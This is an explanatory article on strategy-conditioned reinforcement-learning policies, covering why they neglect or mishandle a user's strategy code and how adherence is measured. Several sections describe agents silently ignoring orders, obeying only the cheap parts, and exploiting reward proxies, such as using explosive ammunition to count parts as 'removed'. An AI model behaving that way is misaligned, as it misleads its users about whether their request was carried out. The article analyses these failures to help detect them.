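# When reinforcement-learning agents ignore, misread or mishandle the strategy they are told to play

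## What is a strategy-conditioned policy, and how can it fail its user?

A strategy-conditioned policy is a decision rule, usually a neural network, that chooses actions based on the current situation and a code for the strategy or style a person wants it to play. Researchers have built such policies mostly for video games and simulated robots. For example, a single network can drive a racing car at full speed or conserve its tyres, and the person can choose between the two at run time without retraining it. The strategy code, written z, may be a label, a vector of weights, a build order or an encoded instruction. Whatever form the code takes, a network can become very good at a game even if the code has no effect on its actions.

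### Policies, rewards and values

Most of these policies are trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. The main alternative is imitation learning, in which the agent learns to copy recorded behaviour. Some systems use both.

Suppose one program controls a whole team in a simulated game of five-a-side football. The state s is everything that matters about the present moment: the positions and speeds of the players and the ball, the score, and the time left. An action a is what a player does next, such as a pass or a sprint. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is a number that the environment returns after each action. A sparse reward could be 0 until the final whistle, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state, here one match.

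The agent learns to maximise its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives an example with γ = 0.99, in which a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. Over a match of 3,000 steps, the same γ would reduce the value of the final result at kick-off to less than a trillionth of its undiscounted value, so long games need a γ much closer to 1. The value function V(s) is the return that the agent can expect from state s onwards. A 1–0 lead with ten seconds left has a value near 1, which is higher than the value of the same lead ten seconds after kick-off.

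### Adding the code

The strategy-conditioned version of the policy is π(a | s, z), the probability of an action given both the state and the code. The reward may depend on the code too. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, split it into two parts:

r(s, a, z) = r_task(s, a) + r_style(s, a, z)

The first part is the task reward, for winning or whatever else the main objective is, and it stays the same under every code. The second is a conditioning reward, which depends on how well the behaviour matches the code. When the code is all zeros the second part vanishes and the agent is free to play as the task reward favours, which makes zero the default code. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

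J(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀, z) + γ r(s₁, a₁, z) + γ² r(s₂, a₂, z) + … ]

The average runs over codes as well as matches, because each episode begins with a draw of z from a distribution p(z) that the designer picks. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2026) note in *Complex Instruction Following with Diverse Style Policies in Football Games* that this reduces to the ordinary problem if the code is treated as part of the state. The standard algorithms therefore still apply, but the code is just a few more numbers in the network's input, and training encourages the actions to depend on it only so far as that raises J.

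A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of the setup above, made up of states, actions, rewards, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (2015) adds a context that selects one such process from a family, each with its own rewards and transition probabilities. The conditioned problem is a special case of this older construction in which a strategy code needs to change only the rewards, just as a coach's order alters what the players earn but not how the ball bounces. The agent can also read its code, whereas *Reinforcement Learning* treats the context as a hidden parameter, like the layout of a randomly generated game level. A strategy is not quite the same as a goal, either. A goal-conditioned agent earns its reward by reaching the goal, so a new goal means a new task. Capobianco and colleagues compare a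 style to an adverb that modifies an unchanging verb, the task.

Conditioning the policy on a strategy z also changes the value function from V(s) to V(s, z), a step that goes back to *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015). They trained one function V(s, g) to estimate the return from any state s for any goal g, where a goal could be a place in a maze or, in principle, an arbitrary reward function. An agent meets only a small share of all state-goal pairs, so the function has to generalise to the rest. One of their designs maps the state and the goal to separate lists of numbers and takes the dot product of the two as the value. In small grid mazes with a single agent, a network trained on half of the goals produced useful behaviour on the other half, and a network trained on goals in three rooms could also reach goals in a fourth. These tests were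 favourable because the goals were squares of the maze and the researchers supplied the true values, which a reinforcement learner would have to discover from rewards. They attribute the success in the fourth room to goals and states sharing the same features, and to the training data already including that room's squares as states. Most strategy codes do not share features with states in this way, because a tactical order does not look like a position on a pitch.

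### Why designers want a code

Capobianco and colleagues write that reinforcement learning typically produces a single near-optimal behaviour. A football team trained only on its win rate, for example, will usually settle on one way of winning. But users often care how a job gets done, as the paper points out. Its example is a cleaning robot that should be quiet while the baby sleeps and quick when guests are about to arrive, so no fixed compromise between noise and speed suits both situations.

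It is hard to write a reward for a style of play such as "defend deep and counter-attack", because a reward function needs numbers. The designer must decide how deep to defend and with how many players, what counts as a chance to counter, and whether a counter-attack that loses the ball after four passes earns anything. Sun and colleagues observe that a command to move an object has a clear test of completion, while abstract tactical instructions often have no rule that settles whether the team has carried them out. Demonstrating the style is no easier, because somebody would have to record it in every kind of match situation. Sun and colleagues call both expert data and human judging labour-intensive.

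A code avoids part of this problem. The designer rewards simple features of play that a program can measure, such as the spacing between players or the number of passes, and the user chooses a combination of them afterwards. Training a separate network for each combination would require 1,024 networks for even ten on-or-off features, and those networks would not share what they learn about controlling a ball.

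### Four kinds of code

The code may be a statistic taken from human games. For the StarCraft II agent AlphaStar, the code is the first 20 buildings and units from a recorded human game, plus a summary of what else that player had (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019).

The strategy may be a vector of reward weights, each setting how much reward the agent gets for one behaviour. A negative weight discourages the behaviour. Capobianco and colleagues use 18 weights for a single agent in the combat game Horizon Forbidden West, covering traps, spear fighting and particular weapons.

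The strategy may be a latent label that gets its meaning only in training. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) gave a single simulated robot a random label in each episode and rewarded it for reaching states from which a classifier could guess the label. One label might therefore come to mean a backflip and another a fall on the face.

The strategy may also be an explicit command. For teams in the battle game Honor of Kings, *Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) encodes a command as one of 144 squares on the map, an action to take there and a time limit, although the agent actually chooses what to do when it arrives.

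Adherence is how closely the measured behaviour matches the behaviour requested, and how well it can be defined depends on the kind of code. It is fairly easy to define for a build order, where one can compare the requested and actual lists, or for a place on the map, where one can measure the distance. A reward weight is vaguer because it sets how much a behaviour counts towards the reward without specifying what the agent should do. If a user sets the weight on deep defending to 0.8 but attacking still earns more reward, a team that attacks has complied on a narrow reading, though the user is unlikely to see it that way. A latent label has no external meaning, so the most one can ask is that the behaviour under it be recognisable.

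### Three failures on a football pitch

Suppose the coach of the five-a-side team has two dials, each running from 0 to 1. One controls how deep the team defends, and the other controls how hard it presses opponents near their own goal. To "park the bus", football slang for crowding players in front of your own goal and mostly giving up on attack, the coach sets depth to 1 and pressing to 0.

The team attacks anyway. It plays as it would under the default code, and it may well win 4–1, so the score doesn't reveal the problem. This is conditioning neglect, a learned tendency to act the same, or nearly the same, whatever the code. In symbols, π(a | s, z) ≈ π(a | s, z′) for any two codes z and z′ in the states that the team meets. If the team drops a little deeper each time the coach turns the dial up, it is partially obeying the code, not neglecting it, even if the coach would like a larger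 response. Neglect also differs from refusal, an explicit decision not to carry out a command, which a system can report to its user. Neglect involves no such decision, and the user gets no notice.

Suppose the team does obey "park the bus", and the coach asks for deep defending and high pressing together. Human players could make sense of this by harassing the opponents as soon as they win the ball, then dropping back in front of goal if they get through. But the network trained with only one dial up at a time, and with both up, the players hover in midfield and neither press nor defend. The pair (1, 1) is an out-of-distribution code, meaning a code or combination of codes that practically never appeared in training. Failing on it barely lowers the objective J, because J is an average over p(z), and a code with a probability close to zero adds almost nothing to that average. *Zero-Shot Context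 Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) sets a stricter target: the policy must stay near-optimal across all the contexts that a test may draw, including those absent from training. A user who has two dials and doesn't know p(z) will probably assume that the policy meets a similar standard.

The last failure is incoherent behaviour after a mid-episode switch, which is a change of the code after the episode has begun. The resulting play fits neither the old order nor the new one. Suppose a football coach whose team is a goal down at half-time switches from all-out defence to all-out attack. Three players run forward, but two stay on their own goal line, and the opponents move freely through the space between them. A short delay does not count as a failure, since players need time to run up the pitch. Eysenbach and colleagues and Capobianco and colleagues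 both draw the code at the start of a training episode and keep it to the end. A policy trained this way gets little training on states that one strategy produced and another must take over.

Neglect can hide the other two failures. A policy that ignores its code won't break down when the code changes mid-game, and it will play as well as usual under any combination of settings. Good results on new combinations or mid-game switches therefore mean little until tests show that the policy responds to its code.

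### Misunderstood orders and impossible ones

A misunderstood instruction can also look like disobedience. If the coach gives instructions in sentences, a translator, often a language model, has to turn them into codes. It may wrongly set depth to 0 for "park the bus", which means to defend in numbers near one's own goal. A team that then attacks is obeying the code it was given. Sun and colleagues separate translation errors from disobedience by building the translator as its own module and scoring its output against labelled codes, using a dataset of 8,600 instructions and without playing any football. But the labels are a convention. The dataset treats "Park the Bus" and "Counter Attack" as separate tactics, while many coaches who call for the first would also want some of the second.

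The other is inability, where no policy could do what the user asked. No team can keep all five players in its own penalty area and also press the opposing goalkeeper. Less obvious cases are hard to recognise. One check is to train a specialist policy on a single code and see whether it does better than the shared policy. Capobianco and colleagues did this for five fighting styles in Horizon Forbidden West, again with one agent and reinforcement learning, and scored adherence from 0 to 1. For spear fighting, the shared policy scored 0.90 and the specialist 0.92. For removing canisters from enemy machines, the scores were 0.37 and 0.34, so the shared policy's low score is only weak evidence that it is at fault. For shock damage, the scores were 0.41 and 0.56. The shared policy does seem to cause some of that shortfall. Some of the rest may come from the game, where the agent must put the machine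 into a shocked state before damage earns the style reward.

The check is more informative when the specialist has higher adherence than the shared policy, because this shows that higher adherence was possible, though the shock specialist won only 71% of its fights, against 99% for the shared policy. A specialist without higher adherence may simply have learned badly. This could be true of the canister specialist, which won 65% of its fights, against 96% for the shared policy.

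## Why would training by reward teach a policy to ignore its code?

Suppose the designers of the football team add the coach's dials to the network's input but still reward it with 1 for a win, whatever the coach has ordered. Nothing in the objective then requires the network to use the code, as a short proof shows.

### A code-blind policy can be optimal

The proof needs three assumptions. The reward r(s, a) does not depend on z, the code does not affect how the game moves from one state to the next, and the draw of z is independent of the starting state. Fix any one code z. The agent now faces the same Markov decision process as it would under any other code. Let J* be the highest expected return that a policy can earn in that process, and let π*(a | s) be a policy that earns it. A strategy-conditioned policy π with its code fixed at z is just one more policy for the same process, so its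 return J_z(π) cannot exceed J*. Its average over codes cannot exceed J* either:

J(π) = Σ_z p(z) J_z(π) ≤ J*

A policy that plays π* under every code, so that π(a | s, z) = π*(a | s), ignores its code. It earns J* whatever z is, so its average is also J*, and no policy does better.

The proof shows that some optimal policy ignores the code, but not that all of them do. If two strategies tie for the best win rate, say 60%, a policy that plays either one on command is also optimal, and obeying the code earns the same reward as ignoring it. But exact ties are rare, and if one strategy wins less often, any policy that plays it on command scores below J*, so training pushes that policy towards disobedience.

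The independence assumption can also fail. Suppose the designers copy each code from a recorded match and then train the team against the opponent from that match, whose strength the team cannot observe. "Defend deep" will tend to come with strong opponents, so training a policy only on wins would reward it for using the code to estimate the opponent's strength. The policy might then respond to "defend deep" with some other tactic that works against strong teams.

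### When obeying costs wins

A conditioning reward can make obedience pay, but only if it is large enough. Suppose strategy A wins 60% of games and strategy B wins 45%, a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, and there is no discounting. The user sends the code for B. Playing A anyway earns 0.60 on average. Playing B earns 0.45 plus a bonus b for obeying, so obedience pays only if

0.45 + b > 0.60, which means b > 0.15.

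Now suppose the bonus is active in only a quarter of training episodes and the policy cannot tell which ones. It can respond only to the average bonus, b/4, and the condition becomes

0.45 + 0.25b > 0.60, which means b > 0.60.

The bonus has to be four times as large, and worth more than half a win. If the policy could tell when the bonus was active, a bonus of 0.15 would be enough, but the policy would learn to obey only in those episodes. A user would then have to send that signal with every order to be obeyed.

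*TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) used a schedule of this kind, modelled on AlphaStar's, for a single StarCraft II agent. The agent first imitated human games and then trained by reinforcement learning. Each reward for matching the build order and units in its code was active with probability 0.25. In several repetitions of their reduced copy of AlphaStar's set-up, the main agent converged within a few days on one of two early attacks. Han and colleagues conjecture that the agents explored too little. The same result could occur if the average bonus was too small to offset the disadvantage of slower strategies. Convergence alone cannot show which explanation is right, because it does not show how the agent responded to each code.

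The gap between two strategies also depends on how much the agent has practised them. Perhaps B would win 55% of games with enough practice, and a bonus of 0.10 would then more than cover the remaining gap of 0.05. But an agent that wins only 45% of games with B at first faces a gap of 0.15, so it stops playing B and never gets that practice.

Real gaps can be much larger than this. Capobianco and colleagues trained a single agent by reinforcement learning in Horizon Forbidden West. Its win rate in the spear-fighting style can fall from close to 1.0 to 0.4 as the weight on the style increases. The agent keeps using the spear because, at a high enough weight, the style reward is worth more than the lost wins.

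### Obeying only the cheap parts

Many orders have several parts, and the conditioning reward may give a separate bonus for each. Suppose strategy B consists of scouting early, which lowers the chance of winning by 0.02, delaying the first attack, which lowers it by 0.03, and building an expensive flying army, which lowers it by 0.10. Together these make up the same gap of 0.15. The designer sets a bonus of 0.06 for each part. The total of 0.18 is above the threshold, which might seem enough to make the agent obey.

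| Behaviour under the code for B | Chance of winning | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A and ignore the order | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Scout and delay, but skip the flying army | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
| Carry out the whole order | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.63 |

Full obedience does beat ignoring the order, but obeying only the two parts that sacrifice little reward beats both. When the sacrifices simply add together, the best policy performs a part only if its bonus exceeds the reward lost by performing it. Giving the 0.18 bonus only for the complete set would close the loophole, since 0.63 is more than 0.60. However, the agent would then earn no bonus for a near miss and might never discover the complete set by trial and error. The sacrifices don't always add together, either. Delaying an attack for an army that never arrives may be worse than attacking at once.

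In a related case, Capobianco and colleagues rewarded their agent under some codes for removing components from enemy machines, and it removed about twice as many under those codes as under the others. But the reward counted a component as removed whether it came off or blew up, and the agent learned to use the Skykiller, a weapon with explosive ammunition that often destroys several parts at once. The agent also favours the Skykiller under the default code, so its behaviour under the removal codes was a variation on what it would have done anyway. In the fire style, the agent sets a machine alight with one weapon and may then switch to a more powerful one, since all damage to a burning machine counts. This follows the reward exactly, but a player who asked for a fire style may have expected the agent to use more fire.

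Two codes can compete in the same way. Capobianco and colleagues write that when a user requests two incompatible styles at once, the agent favours whichever brings the higher return.

### When the state makes the code redundant

A policy may also make little use of its code even when following it would not reduce its reward. By the middle of a StarCraft game, the buildings on the map largely reveal which opening the player chose. A network learning to predict that player's next action can infer the strategy from the map, so the code adds little information.

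Information theory gives a measure of what the code adds. The conditional mutual information

I(A; Z | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | S, Z)

is the reduction in uncertainty about the action, measured by the entropy H, that comes from learning the code when one already knows the state. It cannot exceed H(Z | S), the uncertainty about the code that remains once one knows the state. With two equally likely strategies, this is 1 bit before the first move. If the map later identifies the right strategy with 99% confidence, only 0.08 bits remain.

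*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) and *APT* (2026) turn this into a bound for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and learn by imitation. If the images leave at most ε of uncertainty about the instruction, the best policy that uses only images has a training loss at most ε above that of the best policy that uses both. Both papers add that training is biased towards the images-only policy because it is simpler. The bound shows only that ignoring the instruction adds little to the training loss when ε is small. The bias towards simplicity is a further assumption about how networks learn.

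*LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model trained without any instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time across 24 simulated tasks, against 47.8% for the version trained with them. The instructions were therefore nearly redundant on those tasks, but the version trained with them may still have used them.

To find out whether a policy uses its instruction, one has to make the scene and the instruction disagree. In *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), a robot model trained on two tasks, each with a visual cue that matched the instruction. When the cue and the instruction later pointed to different tasks, the model followed the cue. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *LIBERO-Plus* that the robot models they tested tend to ignore instructions completely, although the models were very sensitive to changes in camera angle. Their result pools several models and does not isolate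 the effect of reinforcement learning.

A policy that doesn't follow an instruction may still encode it, however. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) examined robot policies that tended to go for the original target after the instruction had changed. Their predicted actions still shifted with the wording, and a simple classifier could recover the new target from the network's internal activity.

Reinforcement learning might suffer less from redundancy because the agent also learns how valuable each action is. Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, compared the two kinds of training on single simulated robots that learned from recorded data to reach goals. For each recorded action, they used a state that the robot reached later as the goal. The further ahead this state lies, the less it may reveal about the action. For instance,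 a robot can put three cubes in place in six different orders, and the final arrangement does not show which cube it picked up first. Zhou and colleagues prove that I(A; G | S), where G is the goal, never increases as the goal moves further into the future. Here the problem is that a distant goal leaves the next action open, whereas with the robot instructions the state gave away the goal. A vague strategy code such as "play aggressively" may also leave the next action open.

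In their experiments, a perfect planner gave every policy the same nearby subgoals at test time, so the test was equally hard for all of them. Imitation policies that had trained on distant goals did much worse on these nearby ones. The drop was smaller for reinforcement-learning policies, and its size depended on the algorithm. But under both kinds of training, the policy's actions became less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state, even when the goal was close. Replacing some training goals with unrelated states also reduced success for every algorithm and reduced sensitivity to the goal. By analogy, recorded games with inaccurate strategy labels could teach a network to disregard the labels.

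Zhou and colleagues also tried to restore the lost sensitivity. They started with a method that trains a policy for distant goals to copy the actions of a teacher trained on nearby goals. They then trained the policy to also copy how the teacher's actions change when the state changes. Success on a three-cube task rose from 4% to 30%, and the policy became more sensitive to its goal. This is fairly good evidence that the loss of sensitivity causes some of the failures.

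They explain the difference between the two kinds of training with a bound on how far the trained policy π can move from β, a policy that reproduces the recorded behaviour and ignores the goal:

E[ D(π, β)² ] ≤ E[ Δ² ] / (8α²) + I(A; G | S)

D is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of actions. Δ is the gap in value between the best and worst actions, and α sets how strongly values influence the policy. Imitation has only the information term, while reinforcement learning also has the value term. With strategy codes, the value term may do nothing to stop the policy from ignoring its code. If only the task reward counts, the values separate good actions from bad ones in the same way under every code, so they can move the policy far from the recorded behaviour without making it depend on the code.

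A similar problem, posterior collapse, occurs in variational autoencoders, where an encoder compresses data into a latent variable, also written z, and a decoder reconstructs the data from it. A powerful decoder may learn to predict each part of the data from the parts before it and ignore z, much as a policy may rely on the state and ignore its code. But an autoencoder learns its own latent variable, and its loss penalises the information z carries, so the encoder can empty z of content. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) shows an encoder doing something close to this in a robot system of another kind. Without a reconstruction loss, its latent variable became nearly constant, because nothing else in the training objective penalised a constant. By contrast, a user's strategy code comes from outside and keeps its meaning even when the policy ignores it. A policy trained only on wins may also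 lose nothing by ignoring its code, whereas a decoder that ignores an informative z reconstructs the data less accurately.

### A weak learning signal through the code

Another possible cause is that the weights connecting the code to the actions receive too little signal during training, even when following the code would earn more reward. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, and its preference for the first is ws + uz, where s is the state, z is the code (+1 or −1 with equal probability), and w and u are the weights being trained. Policy-gradient methods make an action more likely if it earned more reward than average, and less likely if it earned less. If an action's reward does not depend on z and u = 0, the adjustments to u when z = +1 cancel those when z = −1 on average, so the expected gradient for u is exactly zero. The adjustments to w need not cancel. If the designer adds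 a bonus for choosing the action that matches z, the expected gradient for u grows in proportion to the bonus, which may be small compared with the reward for winning.

Chance makes a small difference in reward hard to detect. In the earlier example, a bonus of 0.16 makes obedience worth 0.61 and disobedience 0.60. Wins and losses vary so much that the agent would need nearly 20,000 games of each strategy for that 0.01 difference to equal two standard errors. With a bonus of 0.30, about 90 games of each would be enough. A good value function removes some of this noise, but the agent may still learn very little from a bonus barely above the threshold.

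*Continual Reinforcement Learning with Diversity Exploration and Adversarial Self-Correction* (2019) gives much the same explanation for agents that collapse to one behaviour even though their input identifies the task. The agents receive similar rewards in different tasks, so they get little useful training signal. The paper uses this explanation to motivate its method but does not measure the gradients. Zhou and colleagues measured how sensitive a trained policy's actions are to its inputs, not the gradient that adjusts its weights during training. The weak-gradient explanation is therefore still a conjecture.

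### Drift after imitation

Some systems, including AlphaStar, first learn to imitate human games and then train by reinforcement learning. After the imitation stage, the policy follows its code because the recorded players did what the code describes. If the reward then depends only on winning, the proof at the start of this section applies. A policy that has learned to play B when the user asks for B will still try moves from A now and then, and since these win more often, training makes them more likely. The network also uses many of the same weights for every code, so what it learns while playing A can change how it plays under the code for B.

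Han and colleagues' results fit this account. Their agent began by imitating varied human games, and its training penalised moving away from the imitation policy, but it still narrowed to an early attack. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) also treats the loss of variety during reward training as a problem to prevent. However, its pretrained policies choose among behaviours through random noise, so a loss of variety there does not show that a policy has learned to ignore an order. The evidence for drift is indirect because neither study compares adherence before and after reward training.

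There is also evidence that a policy can keep its strategies without any conditioning reward. In *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025) sorted human demonstrations for a simulated robot arm into three patterns and trained a single policy to imitate each pattern under its own code. They then switched to reinforcement learning with a reward for success alone. Afterwards, the robot still had two ways of fitting a book into a caddy, turning it clockwise or anticlockwise. The average distance between trajectories was 26.4, against 10.5 for a policy that went through the same two stages without codes. Because that second policy had no code to ignore, its narrower behaviour shows how reward training affects variety but is not evidence of neglect.

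Yang and colleagues also give conditions under which each code should keep its own pattern. One is that any path between two successful patterns passes through behaviour that fails, which they call a failure moat. Another limits how far reward training may move the policy from where imitation left it. Under these conditions, the pull of the other patterns on the update for one code is at most

√B · √(δ₀ + √(E/2))

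Here B limits the size of the gradients, and δ₀ is the chance, before reward training, that the policy succeeds under one code by using another code's pattern. E limits how far the policy can move, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its old and new distributions over whole trajectories. If δ₀ = 0.01 and E = 0.02, the bound is 0.33√B. With no movement it would be 0.10√B, so allowing even a little movement makes the guarantee much weaker. Because E covers the whole trajectory, a limit of 0.02 over 200 steps allows an average divergence of only 0.0001 per step.

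A failure moat, meaning a range of failing strategies between two that work, is plausible for the book, because a half-turned book does not fit into the caddy. Football probably has no such moat between deep defence and all-out attack. A team can move its defence forward a metre at a time and still win some matches at every stage. If each step wins slightly more often than the last, reward training can lead the team from "park the bus" to its favourite style without passing through a strategy that fails.

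## How can one tell whether a policy uses its code?

The win rate is the easiest thing to measure, but it can rise when a team ignores its code. In the earlier example, strategy A wins 60% of games and strategy B wins 45%. If users ask for each equally often, a team that always obeys wins 52.5% of its games, and a team that plays A whatever the code wins 60%. A designer who watches only the win rate would probably mistake the team's growing disobedience for progress.

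The agent that Capobianco and colleagues trained for Horizon Forbidden West has the same incentive. It wins 99.8% of its fights under the default code but averages about 96% across all 20 styles. An agent that ignored every request and fought in its default style would win more often.

### Changing only the code

A more direct test holds the state fixed, changes only the code, and measures how far the action probabilities move. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions P and Q are identical and grows as they separate:

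KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_a P(a) log₂ [ P(a) / Q(a) ]

Averaging it over a set of test states q gives the distance between the behaviour under two codes:

D(z, z′) = E_{s∼q} [ KL( π(· | s, z) ‖ π(· | s, z′) ) ]

Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, give this general form for comparing any two policies, with KL as one of several possible distances. With many codes, it is often easier to compare each one with the average behaviour. This gives the conditional mutual information, which *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* writes in the same way, with random noise in place of the code:

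I(A; Z | S) = E_{s,z} [ KL( π(· | s, z) ‖ π̄(· | s) ) ], where π̄(a | s) = Σ_z p(z | s) π(a | s, z)

Suppose a football player without the ball can press or drop back. Under the code for pressing, the policy presses with probability 0.8 and drops back with probability 0.2. Under the code for deep defending, these probabilities are reversed. The KL divergence between the two action distributions is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−2) = 1.2 bits. If both codes are equally likely in this state, the policy presses half the time on average, and the mutual information between code and action is 0.28 bits. Both measures would be zero if the policy ignored its code.

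The two measures can give very different results once a match is under way. When the code can almost be inferred from the players' positions, the mutual information is close to zero, even if changing the code would reverse the policy's decision. Changing the code deliberately, or drawing it independently of the state, avoids this problem, but the policy may never have trained on the resulting combination of state and code, such as a team defending in its own penalty area with the code for all-out attack. A large change in its actions might then be a response to unfamiliar input rather than a sign that it is following the code.

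The test is also hard to run in practice. It needs the policy's probabilities, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that these require either access to the model or extensive logs of states and actions. It also needs a baseline for changes unrelated to the code. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) studies a robot arm steered by codes that its own network predicts. Replacing those codes with random ones moved the predicted actions by 133% of their average size, but running the network at lower numerical precision also moved them by 60%. The lower precision altered 74% of the codes, so the 60% combines the effects of the codes and the arithmetic. The paper notes that a causal test would swap the codes and keep everything else fixed.

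Other ways of measuring a network's sensitivity to its inputs can produce conflicting results. Capobianco and colleagues applied two to 100 fights. Saliency measures how much a tiny change in an input would change the output, and it ranked style weights in the top nine places. SHAP estimates each input's average contribution to the output, and it ranked the highest style weight 17th, behind inputs such as the enemy's health. This may be because most style weights are zero in most fights, so their average contribution is small even if they matter a great deal when active.

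### Different actions, same strategy

A policy can pass the action test and still play the same strategy under every code. Fu and colleagues give the example of a simulated football team with one idle player at the back. If that player moves at random under one code and stands still under another, the action distributions differ widely, but the attack is the same. Likewise, a robot arm with spare joints can move its hand along the same path using many different combinations of joint angles.

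In their grid-world example, an agent must cross a small grid from one corner to the opposite one. Two routes zigzag along the diagonal, and a third follows the edge. Most people would call the two diagonal routes similar. The KL divergence becomes infinite whenever one policy takes an action that the other never takes, so it is infinite both between the two diagonal routes and between a diagonal route and the edge route. A bounded measure may not help. One version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives the same value, log 2, for both pairs, and another gives a larger distance for the two diagonal routes (1/2 against 1/8). A measure based on the distance between the squares visited correctly places the two diagonal routes closer together, at 5.7, than a diagonal route and the edge route, at 11.3.

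D and I are averages over states, so they can also be close to zero for a policy that follows its code. Suppose a team makes 3,000 decisions in a match and the code determines only the opening formation. If that decision carries one bit about the code and the rest carry none, the average is about 0.0003 bits per decision, which looks like neglect even though the team plays the whole match in the formation that the coach ordered.

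It is therefore better to report the test results state by state than as one average. Suau (2025) did this in *Breaking Habits* for a single agent in a corridor, trained by reinforcement learning to collect a key and then open a door at the far end. The agent can see its location and whether it has the key. It always started near the key in training, so it almost always had the key by the time it reached the far end, and the key signal was nearly redundant there. Suau compared the action probabilities with and without the key at each location. Agents that learned from raw action values relied less on the key signal than agents that learned from advantages, which are action values minus the average value of the state. The agents that learned from raw action values also did badly when Suau started them at the far end without the key. A low reading in a familiar state may therefore be harmless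 in ordinary play but still predict a failure elsewhere.

### Guessing the code from behaviour

Another test is to train a classifier to guess the code from what the agent does. If there are ten equally likely codes and the classifier is right 10% of the time on new episodes, it is doing no better than chance. *Maximum Entropy Diverse Exploration* (2019) connects this test to the previous one by noting that a classifier can reliably recover the code from a state and an action only if the action distributions under different codes are far apart. It adds that training a classifier is much easier than computing the divergences.

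A classifier can also look at the states that the agent reaches, which leaves out differences in action that have no effect on the game. If q(z | s) is the probability that the classifier gives to code z after seeing state s, then

I(Z; S) ≥ E [ log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z) ]

If two codes are equally likely, and a classifier always gives one of them probability 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, the lower bound on the mutual information between code and behaviour is 0.53 bits out of a possible 1. Because this is only a lower bound, a low value may be due to a weak classifier.

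The code is easier to guess from a longer stretch of play because small differences add up. In the pressing example, a guess based on one decision is correct 80% of the time. A majority vote over five independent decisions of the same kind is correct 94% of the time.

But a classifier can be perfectly accurate even when the policy does the opposite of what the user asked. If a team always attacks when told to defend and defends when told to attack, the classifier can identify the code from its behaviour every time. The classifier may also rely on a trivial habit, such as a player turning on the spot at kick-off under one code. The test may be enough for a latent label, but if the code is an order with a meaning, one has to check whether the behaviour matches it.

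### Requested and exhibited behaviour

The strongest of these tests is a table with one row for each request and one column for each kind of behaviour, measured over whole episodes. If the policy follows its requests, the large numbers lie on the diagonal, where request and behaviour match. If it ignores its code, the rows are identical apart from chance. If it consistently mistakes one request for another, large numbers appear off the diagonal.

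In July 2026, Capobianco and colleagues at Sony published the largest such table among the studies discussed here. Their single agent learns by reinforcement learning to fight one machine at a time. It receives the 18 style weights, which also go to its value function, and data from the game engine rather than images. It chooses its controller inputs five times a second. The task reward gives 0.03 for each point of damage and deducts 500 if the agent dies, and the style reward adds, for instance, up to 7.5 for each point of damage with the spear. Each training update also relabels recorded steps by recomputing their rewards under four other codes. A run takes about three days on one graphics processor, with 100 copies of the game supplying experience.

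The evaluation covered 20 styles: one for each weight, the default, and one that discourages the agent's favourite weapon, the Skykiller. Under each style, five separately trained policies fought 19 kinds of machine in three locations, ten times per combination, for a total of 57,000 battles. The weight for the requested style was at about 95% of its maximum. This extract gives the average damage per battle, in points, for five of the styles. The machines have 2,747 points of health on average.

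| Request | With the spear | With traps | With the Skykiller | To a machine stunned by shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.1 | 198 | 1,917 | 215 |
| Spear | 1,772 | 63 | 17 | 17 |
| Traps | 0.3 | 2,285 | 35 | 212 |
| Skykiller | 0 | 0 | 2,527 | 102 |
| Shock | 4 | 102 | 147 | 888 |

The diagonal dominates here and in the full table of styles measured by damage, so the agent in that game does not ignore the requested style altogether. Adherence, the share of all damage that fits the requested style, ranges from 0.98 to 1.00 for the six weapons and from 0.41 to 0.85 for the seven elemental styles, such as fire and shock. For the three styles that ask the agent to remove parts from a machine, adherence is the share of those parts removed, and it ranges from 0.37 to 0.60. An agent asked to remove one kind of part also tends to remove the others.

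Adherence scores should be compared with the default row. The Skykiller style has an adherence of 1.00, but about three quarters of the agent's damage comes from the Skykiller by default, so a policy that ignored its code would still score roughly 0.76. The shock style scores only 0.41, but requesting it roughly quadruples the damage dealt to stunned machines. By this comparison, the shock code has the larger effect.

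Averages can also describe behaviour that no single policy shows. Under the elemental styles, each of the five policies settled on its own favourite weapons, and the table averages over all five. The table also does not show that a player would recognise the style, because the researchers score most styles by the same damage that earns the style reward.

Capobianco and colleagues ran a smaller test, also with a single agent, in which a simulated humanoid had to walk and the code specified one of three arm poses and a step length. After about 1,000 rounds of training, the conditioned agent met the arm and step requests about 95% of the time. A baseline without the conditioning method never produced the requested arm pose and produced the requested step length about 5% of the time. All the agents were already walking fast enough at the first evaluation, after 50 rounds, so task performance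 could not have distinguished them.

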